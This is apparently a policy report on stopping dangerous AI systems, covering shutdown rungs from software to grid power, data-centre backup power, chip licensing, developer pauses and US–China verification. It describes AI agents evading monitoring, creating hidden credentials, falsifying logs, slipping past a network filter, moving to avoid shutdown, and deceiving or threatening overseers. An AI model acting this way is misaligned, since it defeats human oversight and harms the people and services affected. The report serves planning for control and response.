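The European Commission can legally make companies restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, but this power is slow to use and does not cover most testing before release. The American, Californian and British powers to order an emergency halt have only been proposed. Companies can stop their own models, but no American law written for AI lets a government make them do so.

A willing legislature could pass an emergency power within months. H.R. 9917 would require rules on shutdown capability 90 days after enactment. Reliable outside testing of that capability would take longer, because California will not publish its approval criteria for testers until 2027. Learning from experience which incidents justify an order would probably take years.

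The European Union adopted its powers before any major AI emergency. California's governor vetoed a kill switch requirement in 2024 and asked for a new proposal only after the incidents of 2026. Lieu had a draft of the federal bill before OpenAI's disclosure, but the House has not yet voted on it.

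## Carrying out a halt, from software shutdown to cutting power

A halt order takes effect only when someone disables an account, shuts down a program or cuts the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. Their Brown University paper covers American data centres that run trained models. They conclude that if such a model escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough.

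### Six ways to stop an AI system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most costly. They don't give speeds for these steps, so the speeds in the table are rough inferences from OpenAI's experience in July 2026 and from grid operators' procedures.

| Rung | Who acts | Likely speed | What it stops | Why it may fail |
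|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | Seconds to weeks | Nothing by itself | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoking access | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes, for known accounts | The system's use of networks and outside services | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Minutes to days | Every copy the developer controls | Copies are running on other people's computers |
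| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | Minutes if the operator agrees, longer if a court has to order it | Everything in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's owner | Hours or more | Contact with the outside, while the chips keep running | Someone misses a connection; the legal powers are untested |
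| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Minutes to disconnect, perhaps days to take effect | Everything in the building, once backup power runs out | Backup power, or a move to computers abroad |

Officials need not follow the steps from software shutdown to cutting power in order. A data centre operator may be able to cut power to the servers sooner than a developer can find every copy of a model. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, as saying that stopping a system in one building "could be trivially easy".

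The same article describes a weakness of model shutdown. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that if one company turns off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. This seems too pessimistic for an agent that relies on commercial models, since the agent would stop if every provider refused to serve it. But the providers would have to warn each other within minutes, and an agent that could use a downloaded model would keep running.

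Disconnecting the network poses a similar problem, because a large data centre may connect through many carriers. If it has 20 connections, and officials have an independent 95% chance of closing each one in time, they will close all 20 only about 36% of the time.

### An agent that nobody can switch off

Colgan and colleagues set aside emergencies that threaten civilisation, in which officials might disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The agent also creates extra credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence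 gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

They list four reasons why the earlier rungs could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, the AI system may have turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it, so these failures should not be treated as independent.

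No known incident has gone that far, but Colgan and colleagues see signs of trouble on the first two rungs, because agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring and have used accounts their operators didn't know about.

### Who may cut the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the building, backup power that keeps it running, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. They think a court order is the realistic route if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and they describe grid disconnection as "at best a weak backstop".

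Existing powers to cut electricity to data centres are meant for shortages. After a 2021 winter storm in which more than 200 people died, Texas passed a law in 2025 that allows power cuts to data centres in a grid emergency (O'Donovan, *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*). A dangerous AI model would not be such an emergency if the grid had plenty of power.

PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., has a newer procedure for moving large data centres to backup generators. In January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, PJM asked the US Department of Energy for an emergency order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It notified data centre owners three days later, in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), and has since added the procedure to its emergency manual.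 When supplies run very low and the department has issued an order, large data centres switch to their generators within 15 minutes of PJM's instruction, according to PJM (2026). This frees electricity for other customers without halting any workload.

In August 2026 PJM also asked federal regulators to approve a rule for new data centres that don't bring their own power supply. In a shortage, utilities would reduce or transfer these data centres' demand before cutting off households, the American Public Power Association reports. The rule would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that enter service after 1 June 2027, according to Power Magazine. But PJM says it has no authority to cut off individual sites and would depend on utilities and state governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

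The most useful part of the proposal for an AI halt may be its registry, which would record the location and power draw of every site above 50 MW in PJM's territory. A site that large could hold tens of thousands of H100s. Officials looking for a large cluster could use the registry to identify which utility to contact.

A utility that disconnects a paying customer without clear legal authority risks a lawsuit, so its lawyers may want time to think, though some utilities would probably comply with an urgent government request anyway. The engineer who takes the call also has to know that the order is genuine, since an AI system or a hostile state could fake one to shut down a rival. A law could address both problems by protecting utilities that obey in good faith and by specifying how they confirm an order.

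### Backup power

Data centres have backup power so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt their customers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains how it works in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the voltage drops, batteries take over instantly. They last long enough to ride out a short disturbance or to start the generators, which then carry the load. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel connected to a diesel engine.

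An incident in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, shows how well data centres can switch to backup power automatically. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data centre load switched to backup power, although the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it. Many of the sites had controls that count disturbances and, after three within a minute, move the site to backup until someone manually reconnects it. Roughly 1,260 MW therefore stayed off the grid for hours.

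A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed on 17 February 2025. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing a state agency, reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County that summer left data centres on backup power for several days. The largest loss came on 22 July 2026, when another line failed and about 3,800 MW left the grid without warning, according to PJM.

A government that cut the power line to a data centre would trigger the same automatic switch to backup power. In three days on generators, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP. Some of the Virginia sites may not run AI, and an AI training site may have less backup, because an interrupted run can continue from its last saved copy. Before relying on a grid cutoff to halt a site, officials would need to know which kind of site it was.

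Some data centres may not need the grid. PJM's proposal gives new sites a reason to build their own generation, since those that do would avoid being cut off first. This helps households in a shortage but makes grid disconnection less useful for stopping AI. To halt a site that generates its own power, officials would have to interrupt its fuel supply or get someone inside to turn off the generators.

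A better place for the switch is between the backup system and the chips. Many American computer rooms already have an emergency power-off control for fires, which can disconnect both the normal and the backup supply. An inspector beside it or a willing operator could cut the power in seconds, while a utility might not manage to do so even in days. But a sudden loss of power can destroy whatever is in the computers' memory, including evidence of what the system was doing. If there is time, the operator should first save the logs and a copy of the model.

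### Too many data centres leaving the grid at once

Electricity supply and demand have to match at every moment. If a lot of demand disappears suddenly, the grid's frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause further failures. On 22 July 2026, 2,970 MW of demand disconnected from PJM's grid, and the resulting jump in voltage led another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load dropped from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, nearly 4%. Its operators reduced generation and brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes. NERC allows 30 minutes.

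PJM's first account, in August, reported no significant effect on reliability. In November, PJM wrote that such events "posed serious threats" to the grid. It was then asking regulators for new rules, which gave it a reason to stress the danger, but the two accounts are compatible because the operators dealt with the threat before it did any damage. NERC had already issued a formal warning about data centres in May, which *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) calls historic.

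PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. An order that disconnected all of today's sites at once would cause a loss of load more than two and a half times as large as the one in July. Nobody has tested whether the grid could absorb that.

An orderly halt would avoid most of the danger. If utilities disconnected 1,500 MW at a time, about the size of the 2024 event, and waited ten minutes between blocks, they could take 10 GW off in roughly an hour. These figures are only illustrative, and grid engineers would have to set the real ones, because much depends on where the sites are. In an hour, 100,000 H100s would complete less than 2% of a 10^25 FLOP training run, so the delay matters little for training. It could matter a great deal during a cyberattack, so utilities should disconnect the suspect site first.

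Operators can also reduce the load by stopping workloads gradually while the site stays on the grid, which is another reason to prefer the lower rungs. NERC warns that large loads can also cause problems when they reconnect too quickly, so grid operators should have a say in how fast a site restarts after a halt.

PJM's November proposal would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. The requirement would start on 16 January 2027 for new sites, and existing sites would get at least a year's grace. It should make accidental mass disconnections rarer, but it wouldn't give anyone the authority to order a deliberate one.

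### Stopping the chips themselves

Apart from monitoring, every rung of the ladder requires someone to reach the right company or building. A chip that stops working by itself would avoid this. Petrie (2024) describes one design, called offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*:

1. A regulator issues a licence, which is a small file with a digital signature, for one particular chip and a limited amount of use.
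2. The chip's owner loads the file. The chip needs no internet connection, hence "offline".
3. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, checks the signature and keeps track of use.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until the owner loads a new one.

To order a halt, the regulator stops issuing licences. This has a large advantage over a remote "off" signal, which an owner can block by unplugging the network cable. A smuggled or hidden chip with the right firmware would also stop.

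The length of the licence determines how quickly the halt takes effect. N chips with peak speed p and utilisation u can still perform up to

N × p × u × L

operations if each has just received a licence that lasts for time L. With week-long licences, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP after the regulator stopped signing. Day-long licences would reduce this to about 3.5 × 10^24. Licences lasting a few minutes would be needed to stop an attack in progress, but then any fault in the licensing system would shut down every chip that depended on it. Offline licensing is therefore better for holding a long halt than for starting an urgent one.

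Petrie thinks existing chips could support the scheme within a year if they have certain common security features, which public documents suggest the H100 does. He accepts that someone with physical access could defeat it, though doing so for thousands of chips might be expensive and unreliable. The new firmware would also have to be installed on chips that people already own, and anyone planning to break the rules would refuse the update. By contrast, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of hardware-enabled controls as low, its category for ideas without working prototypes. It rates the readiness of data-centre controls as high.

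*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, a separate processor beside the AI chip would monitor how the chip is used and enforce agreed rules. The design would be open source, and its rules could change over time. It could restrict one kind of workload and leave the rest running, whereas a basic licence turns the whole chip on or off. Neither the hardware nor the on-chip workload checks it would rely on exist yet.

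Nvidia opposes remote disabling in any form. In an August 2025 company statement, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. Such a flaw would be especially dangerous in AI chips because hospitals and power grids may come to depend on them. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could also keep prohibited chips running.

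Supporters reply that the mechanism need not be secret. Customers could know about it, and engineers from several countries could examine the design, as Petrie and colleagues intend. This openness would address the concern about a hidden backdoor, but not the concern about a single point of failure.

Dividing the signing key among several parties would make it harder to steal. If a licence needs signatures from any k of n parties, a thief has to steal k keys to keep chips running illegally. The chips turn off if at least n − k + 1 parties refuse to sign or lose the ability to. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys, and turning the chips off takes three parties. If there are only two parties and both must sign, either one can turn off everyone's chips. Someone would have to choose k and n before the chips were made or updated, and that choice is more political than technical.

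Nvidia's objection is strongest against a switch that can quickly disable every chip in the world, and much weaker against a slow licence that applies only to large clusters. A day's warning would give operators time to notice and fix a false shutdown, but would make the mechanism useless for fast emergencies.

### The developers' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused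 its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

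These pauses were only partial. OpenAI's September pause did not cover less capable models or, apparently, ordinary chat without tools. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Anthropic released a new model the day after its post. Both companies could evidently stop part of their work for weeks and still release products, so a limited halt need not ruin a developer.

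The pauses are weaker evidence about a real emergency, because each company chose what to stop and when, and neither was trying to shut down a system that resisted. The September incident also came less than a month after OpenAI's restart, so the August safeguards had not been enough.

Nobody outside the companies had a legal right to check any of this, so a competitor that wanted to know whether OpenAI's chips were idle had to rely on what OpenAI said. Such statements may be wrong, as OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July showed. In September both companies promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check future pauses if their access covers the list of running workloads as well as the models.

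### Drills and contact lists

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as something to plan for, from detection to containment. Colgan and colleagues, who use its definition, distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary system failures, in which officials can order an owner to act. After a loss of control, there may be no such owner, so responders need to know in advance who else can stop the system.

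According to the appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, responders would have to trace the hardware that a rogue system is running on, for example through its internet address, and try to keep the system from spreading. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check more strictly that their customers are real people, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking the public not to help the system. The identity checks have to be in place beforehand, because a system that already has accounts and money won't need to open new accounts.

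Grid operators offer a good model for the contact list. When PJM instructs data centres to switch to backup power, it uses a standing call system to reach the companies that own the power lines. Those companies contact the local utilities, which contact the data centres, all within 15 minutes. An equivalent list for AI would include developers, cloud providers, data centre operators, internet carriers and utilities. It should name a person on duty and a substitute for each, and include a way to communicate that doesn't depend on systems the AI might have entered.

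PJM also scheduled a drill for 19 May 2026 and asked utilities to report a week earlier how many megawatts could switch to backup power, and how quickly (PJM, 2026). According to a draft of its manual, utilities can disconnect some large customers remotely but may have to send staff to others. An AI halt depends on details like these, which few people would discover by reading a plan.

A useful AI drill would ask a developer, without advance notice, to shut down one real model. Outsiders would then look for copies still running. The drill should measure the time until the last copy stops, because the time until most copies stop is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Developers could start with models they are about to retire, since they would lose almost nothing by shutting those down.

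### Keeping hospitals and other services running

Operators of essential services can prepare a fallback by listing every task that depends on an AI model and deciding which ones people could do by hand for a day or a week. For the others, they need a substitute that the same halt order won't stop. A second model from the same developer, or one in the same data centre, may stop along with the first.

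Shutting down agents takes more care than shutting down chatbots, because an agent may be halfway through a task. A payment might have left one account without reaching another, or a pharmacy order might be only partly complete. Systems that let agents do such work should keep a record that lets a person finish or reverse each step. Hospitals already practise for computer failures, so they could add agent shutdowns to those exercises.

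Planning would also allow narrower orders. If an operator knew which of its servers supported essential services, it could leave those on during a facility shutdown. The exemption would have to be small and open to inspection, since an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would have good reason to move to the exempt servers.

### Copies that survive a halt

Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the sites that can run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that can train one. A server with eight H200s can hold the largest open models, so a cluster of 100,000 H200s has room for as many as 12,500 copies. Shutting down that cluster would not affect a copy on a server elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue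 an order.

Halting the large clusters would still help. One surviving copy has less than a ten-thousandth of the cluster's computing power, so it can run far fewer agents and can't train a successor of similar size in any reasonable time. The remaining danger depends on what a few copies can do. Limited computing power might make a model that steals money harmless, but a model that can help design a weapon may cause harm even if it runs only once.

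The remaining options are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. The first two would cut off hospitals, payments and emergency services across entire regions, and probably also the communications needed to coordinate the response. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists similar measures and says it is unclear whether anything could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers. The best chance of stopping a dangerous model is therefore while it is still confined to a few known data centres, and good security for model weights may do more to keep a later halt possible than any shutdown switch.

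### Readiness

Developers can stop their own models and training runs, and data centre operators can cut power to their own chips. Grid operators can move large data centres onto backup power within minutes during an electricity shortage. American officials have no fast, lawful way to cut power to an AI system whose owner won't cooperate, and no chip on sale stops working if it lacks a licence.

Within months, governments and companies could draw up contact lists, run shutdown drills, map backup power and agree with grid operators on the order in which sites would disconnect. Hospitals and other essential services could write continuity plans in that time. Offline licensing would take at least a year on chips that can support it, and probably longer given the disputes over security. Processors that enforce detailed rules would take several years to design and deploy widely.

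PJM wrote its backup procedure during the winter storm of January 2026, and Texas passed its law four years after the storm that prompted it.

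## Holding a halt across borders

Even if every American developer and utility carried out a halt order perfectly, the American government would soon want to know what Chinese data centres were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A president who expects this will hesitate to order a halt and will want to lift it early.

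Fear that a rival will keep racing can prevent a halt that both governments want. Suppose each government values a joint halt at 10, a race at 4, halting alone at 0, and racing while the other halts at 8. If h is the probability that the rival halts, halting is worth 10h on average and racing is worth 4 + 4h, so a government should halt only if h is above two thirds. A government that gives its rival a 60% chance of complying will race, and if the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 4. Verification raises h, which makes a joint halt more likely.

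### When cheating does not pay

Some governments might prefer to cheat even if they were sure the rival had halted. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss if caught, and p the probability of detection, with compliance worth 0. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average, which is negative when

p > G / (G + L)

If a cheater gains 10 by going undetected and loses 20 if caught, inspectors need to catch more than one violation in three to deter cheating. Detection can therefore be far from perfect and still deter, if the penalty is large and the cheater believes the other parties will impose it.

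The longer a violation takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it. Suppose they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden site with 1,000 H100s. By the earlier estimates, the site needs about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chance of catching it in time is only about 10%. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes nine and a half months, which raises the chance to 63%, so the inspections would deter the larger run but not the smaller one.

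The most important thing the formula leaves out is that the gain may be too large for any penalty to outweigh. A government that expects superintelligence (AI much better than humans at every cognitive task) to give it lasting military dominance might put G at 1,000. With L still at 20, p would have to exceed 98% to deter it. The government might also expect to become too powerful for anyone to punish. Scher and colleagues reply that such a government misunderstands the danger, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders too. If they are right, G is negative, but that makes deterrence easy only if the government believes it.

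Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough to stop the run, so p should exclude violations they discover afterwards. False accusations also raise the required detection rate. If a complying state still faces a probability f of the same punishment, it gains less by complying, and the requirement becomes p > (G + f × L) / (G + L). With f at 10%, inspectors in the first example need to catch 40% of violations instead of a third.

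### A draft agreement for a lasting halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They want to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, which may take decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. They describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would set policy by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the registry, coordinate inspections and propose rule changes. Its director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous. Either council member could veto the change, and it would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

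The main rules are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the limit need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.
- Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, moves it to a declared facility if necessary, and registers it. It updates the register every 90 days.
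- New chips stay under monitoring from the factory to a declared facility, and the council may limit how many the world produces.
- Research that would make general AI more capable, or cheaper to train, is restricted or banned.
- If the technical body cannot establish with enough confidence what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that they are off.

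The last rule lets the agreement begin before most of the verification technology exists, and it gives both governments a reason to pay for better sensors, because these would allow more chips to run. But the United States would probably lose more than China, because American companies have more advanced chips to switch off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement.

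Chips in Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since most countries do not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, which the IAEA applies in Taiwan under a three-way agreement with the United States.

The draft's 120 days would be far too long in a crisis. Scher and colleagues mention a faster option in which countries declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. They think intelligence agencies could locate the large sites in days or weeks. An emergency agreement could therefore shut down the largest data centres first, many of which each government probably already knows about, and keep them off while smaller ones are added.

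### The Pause Button proposal

Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button* (2025) relies more on hardware controls. The researchers propose tamper-proof limits on the FLOP a chip can perform, locks that restrict where a model can run, and offline licences like those already described. Governments would also trace chips, components and users through the supply chain, and restrict supply through export controls, production caps and licensing. The researchers sort these measures by whether they set the rules, enforce them or verify compliance.

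The Pause Button would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit. The higher limit is easier to verify but would leave developers free to train more capable models. Once chips carry the working controls it proposes, a halt could also take effect wherever they are, including in a building that inspectors have never found. These controls are not ready, whereas inspectors can already confirm that a known data centre is off. The MIRI draft would therefore work better for a halt in the next year or two, and the Pause Button's hardware could later make that halt cheaper to maintain.

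### Hotlines and accident notices

Before two governments can halt anything together, one must tell the other that something is wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began operating on 30 August. They chose a teletype line because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through interpreters.

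The hotline was useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought that the United States was joining the war. The hotline prevented that misunderstanding within hours, though it did not end the fighting.

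The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine messages. Washington and Moscow agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them the following year. No single crisis prompted them. Staff on duty around the clock exchange missile launch notices and other information that treaties require. In 2013 the two governments added a channel for cyber incidents, which is the closest precedent for an AI alert. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. The warning got through, but it came months after the hacking it concerned and did not settle the dispute.

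A notice also has to reach the people who would otherwise react. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched on 25 January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they realised the rocket was harmless.

Accident notification has a worse record, because the government that has to send the notice is often embarrassed by the accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect another country's safety, and it came into force in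 October 1986. The other organises help for countries dealing with an accident, and it came into force in February 1987.

The IAEA arranged foreign experts and equipment for Brazil in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source and four people died. In the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan reported to the IAEA, but the agency's head flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for better information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, apparently from the southern Urals. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none admitted to an accident that could explain it. A notification duty works much better if other countries can detect the event themselves. They can detect fallout that drifts over their borders, but a model that has escaped its developer's control may leave no sign that a foreign government would recognise.

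### The American–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China first tried to hold formal talks on AI dangers in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation in Switzerland treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

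In September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which do not define an incident and are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue.

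On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

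Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump also told reporters that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not discussed definitions. He remains opposed to what he calls "globalist regulation".

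The planned US-China AI incident channel most needs a definition of which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests sending a notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but produce more alerts than Chan's. The governments could use both, with technical staff handling break-ins and an immediate call to senior officials for serious harm.

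Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report incidents, or it will have nothing to pass on. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so no hotline could have carried that warning sooner. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident it knew about, which could further delay a warning to other governments.

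A channel between the United States and China would also exclude other affected countries. Australia, for example, reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA. A wider notification convention could cover such cases. Its assistance rules could follow those of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, for example by having governments lend technical teams to a country that cannot trace an attack itself.

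Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, a joint halt is a long way off. Either government could still use the channel to propose one, but if it reported that its chips were off, the other would need inspectors to confirm it.

Some of the pressure to go further comes from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but only governments can arrange for inspectors to enter data centres in each other's countries.

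### Responding to a violation

The MIRI draft sets out a sequence of responses, from a question to an attack.

| Response | Who decides | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member country | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The suspect can finish a run in that time |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | The United States or China can block an inspection of itself |
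| Finding of a violation, followed by extra monitoring, loss of chips or a call for sanctions | Executive Council, by consensus | No deadline | The same veto; sanctions work slowly |
| "Protective action", such as sabotage, seizure or a military strike | Any member country | Immediately in an emergency | War |

In five days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 17 times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and accept that even five may be too many. A simple improvement would be to switch off the suspect cluster as soon as another government asks for an explanation. To discourage frivolous requests, the draft could limit each government to a small number a year, just as it already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

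The veto is a more serious flaw. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could veto the inspection and then any finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can block an inspection. The draft stations inspectors permanently at declared sites, so the veto matters mainly for hidden ones, which are the sites challenge inspections are meant for. If the council were blocked, governments could only impose their own sanctions, take protective action or leave the agreement. The draft would be safer if a council member had no vote on inspections of its own territory. Both governments might refuse to sign on those terms, though both accept the same principle for chemical weapons.

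Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal after years of pressure, but they did not stop North Korea from building more bombs. They are too slow to interrupt a training run. Their main use is to raise L, so that a government considering cheating expects to regret it.

Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty for violations is probably the end of the halt. A government that catches its rival cheating can restart its own chips within hours, without anyone's permission. This threat deters a government that values the halt, but carrying it out starts the race the agreement was meant to prevent. A proportionate penalty would let the injured side restart a limited number of chips, under observation, until the violation ends.

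Scher and colleagues include force because they think the agreement needs a credible last resort, and they prefer to state openly the conditions for using it. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must announce its purpose and what would make it stop. The attacker may not seize territory or try to change a government. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in December 1998.

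Those precedents also show that force can disrupt verification. Inspectors left Iraq before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes of 2025. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips inside, but the attacked government would probably expel inspectors from all its other sites. Losing those inspections might be acceptable if one known building held the only dangerous project, but much less so if the government had other projects hidden elsewhere.

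### Ending a halt, and what builds up meanwhile

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Lifting the main restrictions would require an amendment approved by consensus of the Executive Council. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years, but only council members could change it.

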